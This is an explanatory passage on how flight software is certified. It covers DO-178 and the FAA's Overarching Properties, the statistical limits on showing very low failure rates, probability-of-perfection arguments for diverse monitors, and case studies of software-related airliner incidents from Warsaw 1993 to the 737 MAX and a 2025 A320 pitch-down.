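A more ambitious American project set out to replace the long list of objectives with a few general properties. It began at an FAA workshop in 2015, and a working group from industry and government eventually settled on three, called the Overarching Properties. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give their wording, which amounts to the following:

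- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people responsible need, including what safety requires.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that description says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

For the fire detector, Intent would fail if the smoke threshold were too high, Correctness would fail if the program ignored the threshold, and Innocuity would fail if a leftover maintenance function could silence the alarm in flight.

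The Intent property addresses a gap in DO-178C, which has no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete. But using the properties still means assuming that the people responsible know enough to express what they need, and relying on a separate process for the safety assessment, as DO-178C does.

The group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties. Trial projects exposed deficiencies in any approach based on criteria, so in 2019 the group published the properties alone. In 2022 it published an introduction to building and assessing arguments about them. The group's experience is the best evidence for the objection about assessors. Its specialists wanted a simpler basis for approval but could not reduce the judgement to a checklist, so somebody has to evaluate each argument.

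Daw and Holloway (2025) accept this. Under a standard, a developer negotiates with the regulator over how to meet the objectives, but with the Overarching Properties the developer must also propose and justify the objectives themselves. They think checklists work well for mature technology, where people agree on what is needed, and that the Overarching Properties are for technology where people don't agree. This proposal is much narrower than one that would replace DO-178C even for a fuel computer.

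They list more than a dozen trial applications, including an autopilot, code-generating tools and a drone's geofencing system, which keeps it inside a permitted area. In one trial, on software that monitors a backup battery, the engineers established Innocuity but could not fully establish the other two properties, because their data didn't represent real conditions well enough. The method can therefore at least reveal when the evidence falls short. But the trials are mostly demonstrations, and none compares the faults left in products approved in the two ways.

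The properties are not yet an accepted route to approval. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study published in July, says the FAA and NASA are still considering the properties as a foundation for such a route. The study applies them to a hypothetical Level A system for steering an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

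## Can a failure rate be shown for flight software?

The target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and two papers published in 1993 explain why nobody can test a program for long enough to show that it meets that target. If regulators could measure how often a new program fails, they could approve any software that met the target, however it was built, and researchers could compare standards by comparing the failure rates of software built to them.

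Some engineers doubt that software has a failure rate at all. Daniels and Tudor argue that because a program doesn't wear out, its reliability is either 1 or 0. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a fault is there from the start. But nobody knows when the circumstances that trigger it will next occur, so engineers can treat the failures as random events with some average rate.

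### How long a test would take

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99 percent confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 1 percent chance of completing it. That happens when λt is about 4.6, so the test takes 4.6 billion hours. One copy of the program, running day and night, would need about 525,000 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives the same 4.6 billion hours, and 3 billion for 95 percent confidence.

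Even if all of the world's 27,000 commercial jets ran the same program and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 57 years to reach 4.6 billion hours. After a failure or a change to the code, the count would normally start again. Testers would also have to notice every failure and reproduce the conditions of airline flying, including how often each condition occurs.

Real tests are much shorter by comparison. Dunham and Pierce (1986), in *An Empirical Study of Flight Control Software Reliability*, ran three versions of a light aircraft's pitch control program for about 78,000 simulated flight hours and found four faults in one version. Even without failures, the run would have supported a claim of only about one failure in 17,000 hours.

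Developers usually fix a fault when a test exposes it, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from such fixes, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

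Testing finds the frequent faults first, and the rest take longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system in which a 3.6-fold improvement in the average time between failures took nearly 12 times as much running time. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a fresh failure-free run before they can trust the repair.

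### What a failure-free run tells you

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief, expressed as probabilities, and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

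A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 percent chance of completing a further ten-hour flight without failure (1,000 ÷ 1,010), but only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To have a 50 percent chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must therefore already have run a billion hours without failure.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident after testing, but most of that confidence comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to show an even chance of a million failure-free hours and is willing to test for a thousand. That person must more or less believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

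A developer's good record can't easily justify such a strong belief. If all n earlier projects succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. This calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two programs are.

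Identical copies of a program fail together, but separate teams can write different versions, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million test cases on each. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

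Better programs might fail together less often, but Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test could establish this. If two of the three versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see it happen. They might then conclude that the versions failed independently and claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

Using separate versions of the software still appears to help. Airbus does this in its flight controls, which have flown for very many hours, apparently without a critical failure in the parts where the versions differ. But that evidence came only after years of service, and it doesn't show how much separate versions would help a new system.

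### Where measurement does work

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day has few chances to fail, so if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can test to a one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

A failure rate is easier to show for the software that protects a nuclear reactor, because that software acts only when something goes wrong. Testers need about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand demands with 99 percent confidence, and 46,000 for less than one in ten thousand. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s ruled out assuming a figure better than one in ten thousand for safety-critical software, so plant designers who needed a lower failure rate had to provide separate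 protection.

Daniels and Tudor dispute even these modest calculations. The statistical models usually treat software as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials with the same chance of success each time, but a program may not behave that way. If it counts its runs in a memory location that cannot hold a number above 65,535, it could work perfectly 65,535 times and fail on the next run.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that such examples violate the conditions for using the model. That seems mathematically right, since a program that counts its runs isn't repeating the same trial. But Daniels and Tudor also have a practical point, because a tester may not know that the counter exists. The dispute matters most for modest targets, since both sides agree that testing can't show a failure rate of one in a billion.

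The committee behind DO-178B looked at methods for estimating the chance that errors remain after verification and decided that none gave enough confidence to use. Littlewood and Strigini saw a resulting gap in aircraft certification, because regulators demand a very low failure rate but accept evidence that falls far short of showing it. Daniels and Tudor think that nearly 30 years of safe service have since made the gap less worrying.

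*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) took a position between the two. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argued that developers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. A developer who does only what the standard requires may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

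### From correctness to a failure rate

DO-178 produces evidence of correctness, so Rushby looks for a way to turn that evidence into a failure rate. He does this using the probability of perfection, an idea he credits to Littlewood and, separately, to Bertolino and Strigini. A program is perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Unlike correctness, perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, so a program that faithfully follows an unsafe requirement is correct but imperfect.

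Nobody can be certain that a large program is perfect, but an assessor might think it probable, and more probable at Level A than at Level B. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so its chance of failing is the sum of two parts:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

A perfect program never fails, so the first part is zero. That leaves

P(fails) = P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

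If assessors can put an upper limit on each of these two probabilities, the chance of failure is at most the product of the limits. This partly answers Rushby's conundrum, because more evidence of correctness lowers the chance of imperfection, which lowers the chance of failure.

Nuclear and aviation regulators each use only half of the formula. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect (a probability of 1) and rely on testing to show that it seldom fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on evidence that the software is perfect. Each could gain by using both halves. If nuclear regulators accepted that a modest amount of verification left only a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, testers would need about 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600 to support the same overall claim.

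Taken literally, aviation's approach would require less than a one-in-a-billion chance that a Level A program is imperfect. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this and makes a rough estimate instead, which depends on several assumptions:

- Recent flight software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. Rushby infers this from a handful of incidents in which the software had flown for far less than a billion hours.
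- The tests of whole systems and aircraft are enough to show that an imperfect program would fail less than once in a thousand hours. Rushby calls this plausible, but developers don't claim credit for it under DO-178B.
- The formula, which gives the chance of failure on a single demand, also works for failures per hour.
- One average can describe programs of different sizes, ages and makers.

Dividing one in ten million by one in a thousand gives a chance of imperfection of about one in ten thousand for Level A.

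If the overall failure rate stays the same, assuming better testing lowers the estimate of how well the standard works, because faults that rarely show must be present in more programs to cause the same number of failures.

| If an imperfect program fails on average once in | the chance that a program is imperfect is |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |

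The last row may be nearer the truth. If one program in ten thousand were imperfect, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that a thousand programs included even one. Incidents have already exposed several flawed programs, so the share of imperfect ones is probably higher than Rushby's figure, unless few of those programs were Level A or the industry has written many thousands of Level A programs. The figure is still a good reason to examine the standard more closely, which is mainly why Rushby offers it.

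Showing that a program has a one in ten thousand chance of being imperfect would still be valuable, because a perfect program never fails. A program that fails exactly once per billion hours on average has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet that flies 500 million hours. If an assessor is justifiably 99 percent sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1 percent, however large the fleet. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this lifetime freedom from failure as one reason for making such claims. Assessors still need tests and early service to guard against the 1 percent chance that the program is imperfect, since an imperfect program might fail on its first day.

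### Adding a simple monitor

It is easier to believe that a program has no faults if the program is small. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what a designer gains by pairing a complex system with a simple one. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems for shutting down its reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in every thousand times it was called on. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so one could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

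Here A is the complex system and B the simple one. The plant is safe if either works, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Knowing that B is imperfect doesn't help an assessor predict whether A will fail on a given demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, the plant fails at most once in a million demands.

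The same multiplication would be wrong for two ordinary programs. If one fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary with the input.

On an aircraft, B can be a monitor that checks a few safety conditions while A does the work. A fuel monitor might check only that the fuel in the tanks feeding the engines stays above a minimum level. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the fuel computer, and the crew or a backup takes over. The monitor turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function, which is usually easier to handle. ARP 4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, discusses designs of this kind. If A had Rushby's rate of one failure in ten million hours and the monitor had a one in a thousand chance of imperfection,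 the bound would be one failure in ten billion hours.

That figure leaves out mistakes that affect both systems. If engineers set the minimum fuel level too low, the fuel computer and the monitor could both follow it and let an engine stop. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the chance of a shared mistake. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which C is one in 100,000, a limit that British nuclear assessors use, and each system's chance of failure is one in a thousand. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and the shared mistake accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

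If the monitor is based on the same requirements as the software, a mistake in them affects both. This limits the monitor's value for airliners, since most known faults in flight software come from requirements. Rushby proposes taking the monitor's conditions directly from the aircraft's safety analysis instead. That should help with errors in writing the software requirements, but not with a hazard that the safety analysis missed. A monitor can also raise a false alarm and shut off a working system, so designers have to count that risk as well.

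### Whose probabilities are they?

Littlewood and Rushby interpret the chance that a program is imperfect as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same developers, using the same methods, might have written for the same problem. Nobody can write all those programs, so in practice an assessor supplies the number as a degree of belief.

Assessors' beliefs about the two systems may also be linked. Someone who sees the fuel computer fail in a test may suspect that its makers misunderstood the requirements, and so become less confident in the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby's term C is meant to account for that link. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, looked for conservative bounds when the beliefs aren't independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, required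 the simple system to be only "quasi-perfect" rather than perfect, with a chance of failure too small to matter in practice.

This later work is conservative in that it assumes the worst about anything the assessor hasn't specified. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats the simple case of an expert who makes a claim and states a level of confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The expert hasn't said how often the system fails if that claim is wrong, so in the worst case it fails on every demand. The overall chance of failure on a demand could then be as high as about 1 in 100, a thousand times worse than the claim. To support even 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.9 percent confident in the original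 claim.

The calculation shows how much of a safety claim depends on the expert's doubt, but not whether 99 percent was a reasonable figure. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and their formula shows how much evidence that would take. To be 99 percent sure of a new program from past successes alone, an assessor would need 98 similar programs, all perfect. Rushby's figure of one in ten thousand would take 9,998. Nobody can confirm that even one program is perfect by watching it fly, because the next flight might expose a fault.

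Assessors therefore have to rely on evidence about how people built and checked the program, even though, according to *The Use of Formal Methods*, nobody has reliably shown that particular methods produce better software. Mathematical proof is stronger evidence than a record of good process, but a proof can contain mistakes or start from a wrong description of the world. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in either case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

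Two honest assessors could examine the same fuel monitor, and one could put the chance that its software is imperfect at 1 in 100 while the other put it at 1 in 10,000. No feasible test would show which estimate was closer. Stating the estimates at least exposes the disagreement. Under DO-178 it stays hidden, because a Level A approval doesn't record how likely anyone thought it was that the software was perfect.

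## What accidents and incidents show about software faults

Nobody can measure the failure rate of flight software before it enters service, but investigators can study what goes wrong afterwards. Before 2018, defenders and critics of DO-178 agreed that no airline had lost an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure, which was true only on a narrow reading.

### What "ascribed to software" leaves out

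The wording of the claim varied. In 2011 Rushby counted only crashes, and limited the claim to places where airlines and airspace met North American and Western European standards. In 2014 Daniels wrote of "software failure" and "hull loss" accidents, which destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond repair. By 2022, after two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, Daniels and Tudor had narrowed the claim to software that was built to the standard but failed to meet its requirements.

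Counting only crashes leaves out Qantas flight 72, which landed but had 12 people seriously injured on board. In his slides, Rushby calls it the one accident likely to be attributed to software. Korean Air flight 801, which hit a hill in Guam in 1997, is left out if only software on board counts. Rushby notes that investigators partly attributed that crash to a misconfigured database on the ground.

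The hardest case is a Lufthansa A320 on a passenger flight that ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Two people died and fire destroyed the aircraft. The software prevented the crew from using the thrust reversers and the wing panels that reduce lift until it received certain signals that the aircraft was on the ground, and those signals came several seconds late. Daniels cites the accident as a case in which the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in an unforeseen circumstance. The official inquiry put the main blame on the crew's decisions. The software's behavior was partly responsible for the loss of the aircraft, but nobody counted it as a software failure because the program had done what its specification said.

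Accident investigators tend to use a broader test. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), for example, calls something a contributing factor if the event would probably not have happened, or would have been less serious, without it. Software can therefore be a contributing factor even if it met its requirements.

### A failed sensor that came back into use

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth when the pilots' displays showed it flying too fast and too slow at the same time. The nose rose, and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, then had to pull back the thrust levers because the automatic throttle was adding power. When the pilot tried each of the two autopilots again, the aircraft banked and pitched down, so the pilot flew it back to Perth by hand.

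The trouble began in the unit that measures the aircraft's motion, which has six accelerometers and software that should ignore any that fail. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) sets out the sequence:

1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a zero reading, but this one gave a high reading. The software excluded it.
2. The unit restarted whenever somebody shut down the aircraft's electrical system and turned it on again. The start-up routine didn't check the stored record of the failure.
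3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for the flight controls.

The error was in every version of the software. Other functions had hidden its effect until December 1998, when a new version changed them to make the unit easier to repair. Boeing and the unit's maker had run verification tests, but none combined a high reading, a restart and a second failure. The developers had followed DO-178A, along with changes then going into its successor, DO-178B.

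A filter in the flight control computers made the upset less severe. Boeing had included it to reduce the effect of bad readings from the unit and kept it even after analysis concluded that such readings could not occur.

It is hard to say whether the program met its requirements. If they required it to ignore every failed accelerometer, the program violated them and testing missed the fault. If they didn't cover failures from before a restart, the requirements were at fault. The ATSB report calls the problem an algorithm error, but says testing was limited to the original specification. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, call it a bug and say the early versions implemented a requirement incorrectly. They add that outsiders can't easily check how the manufacturer chose its tests, because the design records are probably commercially sensitive.

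The reviews required by DO-178 had a fair chance of catching this fault. At Level C and above, reviewers must check that the algorithms are accurate, and a reviewer could have asked what happens to the list of failed sensors after a restart. Measuring test coverage would probably not have helped, because tests can execute every line of a program without reproducing the sequence of events that triggers a fault.

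Johnson and Holloway argue that when a product fails after approval under a standard based on the development process, the flaw may lie in the process, so other products built the same way come under suspicion. The manufacturers corrected the fault, reviewed the rest of the unit's software for similar problems and found none.

### Eight hours without a warning

The A340 that lost engine power on its way to London in February 2005 is a clearer example of bad design. Its two fuel computers had needed resetting before take-off, and one failed again soon afterwards. According to FlightGlobal, automatic fuel transfer from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight. The first engine lost power about eight hours later.

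The pilots first suspected a leak. When a second engine began to fail, they opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, and that engine recovered. They then realised that there was still fuel in the centre, tail and outer wing tanks, and transferred some of it manually.

*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains why there was no low-fuel warning. As in Rushby's account, the fuel computer in charge could no longer communicate but didn't hand over control. A separate device also measured the fuel and could have triggered a warning. But the warning computer was designed to ignore that device as long as at least one fuel computer was working, and its logic still counted one as working.

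The system therefore had one backup for control and another for warnings, and the same partial failure disabled both. Rushby counts this as a requirements fault. A tester working from the requirements would have checked that the warning computer ignored the separate device in these conditions, and would have recorded a pass. The engineers who analysed the fuel system's safety had a better chance of catching the mistake, by asking what would happen if a computer kept running but couldn't communicate.

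### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

Engineers can anticipate a type of failure and still miss one form of it. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three motion-sensing units began sending brief false readings. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts.

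The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so an altitude, for example, could be sent out labelled as an angle. The computers had an algorithm to deal with false values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a reading jumped, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present when that time ran out, they could accept it as valid.

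The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) describes the algorithm as generally very effective and the problem as a limitation of its design. The code implemented the design correctly, so it would have passed tests against that design. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate is within the limit of one in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, a category that covers serious injuries to a small number of passengers, but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. A single event is weak evidence of the true rate, but the choice of category can determine whether a fault meets the safety goal.

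### The 737 MAX

Choosing the wrong category had far worse results on the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a function in the flight control computers called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.

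Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, made the control column feel too light at a high angle of attack. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to bring the nose down. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. Pilots could counter a movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

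The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

This was allowed because Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause a disaster applies only to catastrophic conditions. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabilizer movement in a simulator, but not to the false sensor reading that could cause it. A false reading would also have set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, dividing the pilots' attention.

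Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. They found that wrong assumptions about how the crew would respond had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable, and that the design met all the certification requirements. The MCAS code did what its specification said. A software team could have met every DO-178 objective and delivered the same program, because the errors were in the hazard assessment and the system requirements the team received.

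The MAX did have one implementation fault, in different software. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every aircraft whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The display software supplied to Boeing showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, a few months after deliveries began, and decided the fix could wait for a later update. Lion Air had not bought the option, so its pilots saw no alert. The Indonesian report lists the missing alert among the contributing factors, though nobody can know whether the alert would have saved the flight.

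Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shut off when they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

A newer case doesn't yet fit either category. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice says this probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch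 and roll the aircraft.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable to solar flares, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day, requiring airlines to remove L104 before the next flight with passengers.

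Most of the affected aircraft had to return to the previous software version, L103+. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counted about 550 affected aircraft in the United States and estimated three hours' work on each, at a labour cost of $255. About 1,000 older aircraft worldwide needed new hardware, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

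Radiation can upset any computer, because a high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. The main one is to have several channels do the same calculation, so that the others outvote the one with the flipped bit. Software can add protection by keeping spare copies of important data. Daniels helped to write the A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed, and restored any copy that became corrupted.

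Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't check, without enough protection in the software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list was astonished that the developers had got the system right, then got it wrong when they developed it further. Thales, which makes the ELAC, said it was not responsible for the software in question.

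The NTSB has not confirmed the radiation explanation. According to its record, the investigation is still open, and Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Investigators also sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing, and later brought in German investigators, advised by the equipment maker Northrop Grumman LITEF. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still refers only to a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install other versions besides L103+.

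If Daniels is right, the requirements may have omitted protection against flipped bits, or the programmers may have left it out. Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem, because they check what a program does when the computer's memory is working. The companion volume explaining DO-178C's objectives also lists such defences, including storing critical values three times. But the objectives would enforce one only if it was a requirement.

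The order to go back to L103+ also resembles one from 2005, when the FAA told all 777 operators to reinstall an earlier software version in which other functions hid the error. In both cases the older software was safer because a later change had exposed the problem or introduced it.

### Requirements or code?

These cases fit Daniels's claim better than Rushby's. Daniels claims that very few incidents came from software that failed to meet its requirements, while Rushby makes the stronger claim that none came from programming errors.

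| Case | Reason to blame the requirements | Reason to blame the code |
|---|---|---|
| A320, Warsaw, 1993 | The software waited for the signs of landing that it was told to wait for | None reported |
| 777, Perth, 2005 | No test requirement covered a restart between two failures | The program reused a sensor that it had already excluded |
| A340, fuel, 2005 | The warning computer followed its rule for ignoring the separate device | None reported |
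| A330, Qantas 72, 2008 | The algorithm's design didn't cover two spikes 1.2 seconds apart | None reported |
| 737 MAX, MCAS | The requirements allowed one sensor to move the stabilizer repeatedly | None reported |
| 737 MAX, sensor alert | None, since Boeing had asked for the alert on every aircraft | The display software left it out on some aircraft |
| A320, JetBlue, 2025 | Nobody may have asked for enough protection | Programmers may have left the protection out |

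Four of the seven cases are requirements faults, one is an implementation fault, and the other two are disputed or unresolved. Seven well-known cases are not a representative sample, and the evidence behind the general claim is not much better. Rushby relied on incident reports and what he called anecdotal evidence. Daniels relied on a compendium of computer-related incidents that Peter Ladkin keeps at Bielefeld University, and made a claim about "the majority" without giving a count. The compendium collects notable events, so it can't show how common each kind of fault is among all faults in service. Its page on the 777, RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*, also gives the wrong date for the upset.

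Coding faults may also be underrepresented in the incident record because they often do little harm. Daniels accepts that even Level A software is far from free of defects. An airline that finds a display fault may report it to the manufacturer, which fixes it in the next update, and no accident investigator hears of it. The record is therefore better evidence of which faults hurt people than of which faults exist.

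Whether a fault counts as a "requirements fault" also depends on how detailed the specification is. Code can violate a requirement only if somebody has written one, so a less detailed specification allows fewer coding faults. The 777's program, for example, would be wrong if its specification required it to remember failures across restarts, but correct if the specification omitted that requirement.

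Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by labels alone. In the A340, Qantas and MCAS cases, the software did what it was deliberately designed to do, so the faults were not programming slips under any reading of the specification.

### What this means for checking code against requirements

This record is evidence that DO-178 works as a check on code. It also suggests that more checking of the same kind would prevent few of the accidents that still happen. If Boeing's contractors had written twice as many tests for MCAS, for example, they would have confirmed more thoroughly that the software worked as designed, but the design was to push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

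Some requirements faults fall within the standard's scope, though. Boeing's engineers chose to use one sensor and set the hazard category before the software team had anything to verify, but the 777's error was in an algorithm inside the software, where DO-178 requires reviews.

Rushby sees the step from system requirements to software requirements as the weak point and proposes extending safety analysis into the software requirements. Rockwell Collins has reported good results from model checking, in which a tool checks whether any state a design can reach breaks a stated rule. For the A330, the rule might have been that bad data from a single unit must never make the aircraft pitch down. A tool that allowed for the timing of the data might have found the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Rushby thinks system requirements are too abstract for standard model checkers and recommends newer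 tools that can handle quantities such as time without fixing every detail.

A tool like this would have been less useful for MCAS. It would have shown that one faulty sensor could move the stabilizer, which Boeing's engineers already knew. They were wrong about how pilots would respond, and a tool would have needed that information as an input. Testing Boeing's assumption with real pilots facing the full set of alarms would have been the better remedy.

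Johnson and Holloway recommend that requirements for fault-tolerant software cover several components failing together. The 777's unit could keep working for years with broken parts, which saved airlines money but hid how little protection was left. The aircraft had been logging an internal fault message for maintenance staff, but the airline was not required to act on it.

### Lives saved, and crews who coped

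Software in airliners has very likely saved far more people than it has killed, because ground-proximity warnings have nearly ended one of the deadliest kinds of accident. Nobody can list the crashes that warnings prevented the way investigators can list the crashes that happened. Software also limited the damage in some of these incidents. The 777's filter softened the upset, and the JetBlue autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch-down.

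On other flights, pilots compensated for software faults. The 777's crew had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the designers thought the unit's backups made one unnecessary. Boeing added one in December 2006. The A340's crew worked out for themselves that fuel wasn't moving between the tanks.

Crews don't always manage this. A 1999 Boeing magazine article cited by the ATSB counted more than 300 accidents and incidents involving false information on the flight deck since October 1988, including some unrelated to software. In 1996, two Boeing 757s crashed after blocked air-pressure sensors gave their crews false readings, killing 259 people. According to the article, well-prepared crews could probably have prevented these accidents. That is a reason to improve training, but also a reason not to rely on pilots as the last defence.

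On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same false sensor reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, cut the electric power to the stabilizer, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the cut-off switches or that the stall warning had been active throughout the flight, so the next morning's crew did not know about either.

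## Do the standard's requirements find faults?

Accident reports suggest that flight software seldom departs from its requirements in a dangerous way, but they don't show which DO-178 objectives are responsible for this. Finding out requires counting the faults that each check catches and misses. Researchers have tried this on a simulated spacecraft and a military transport aircraft, but both sets of results are hard to interpret.

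### NASA's planetary lander

Between 1977 and 1994, NASA's Langley Research Center ran a series of experiments on how software fails. In the early ones, several programmers each wrote the same small program, such as one for tracking missiles, and researchers compared their versions with one known to be correct. Some faults caused errors far more often than others, and one fault could hide another. The last experiment, the Guidance and Control Software project, used a harder problem and required the programmers to follow the aviation standard.

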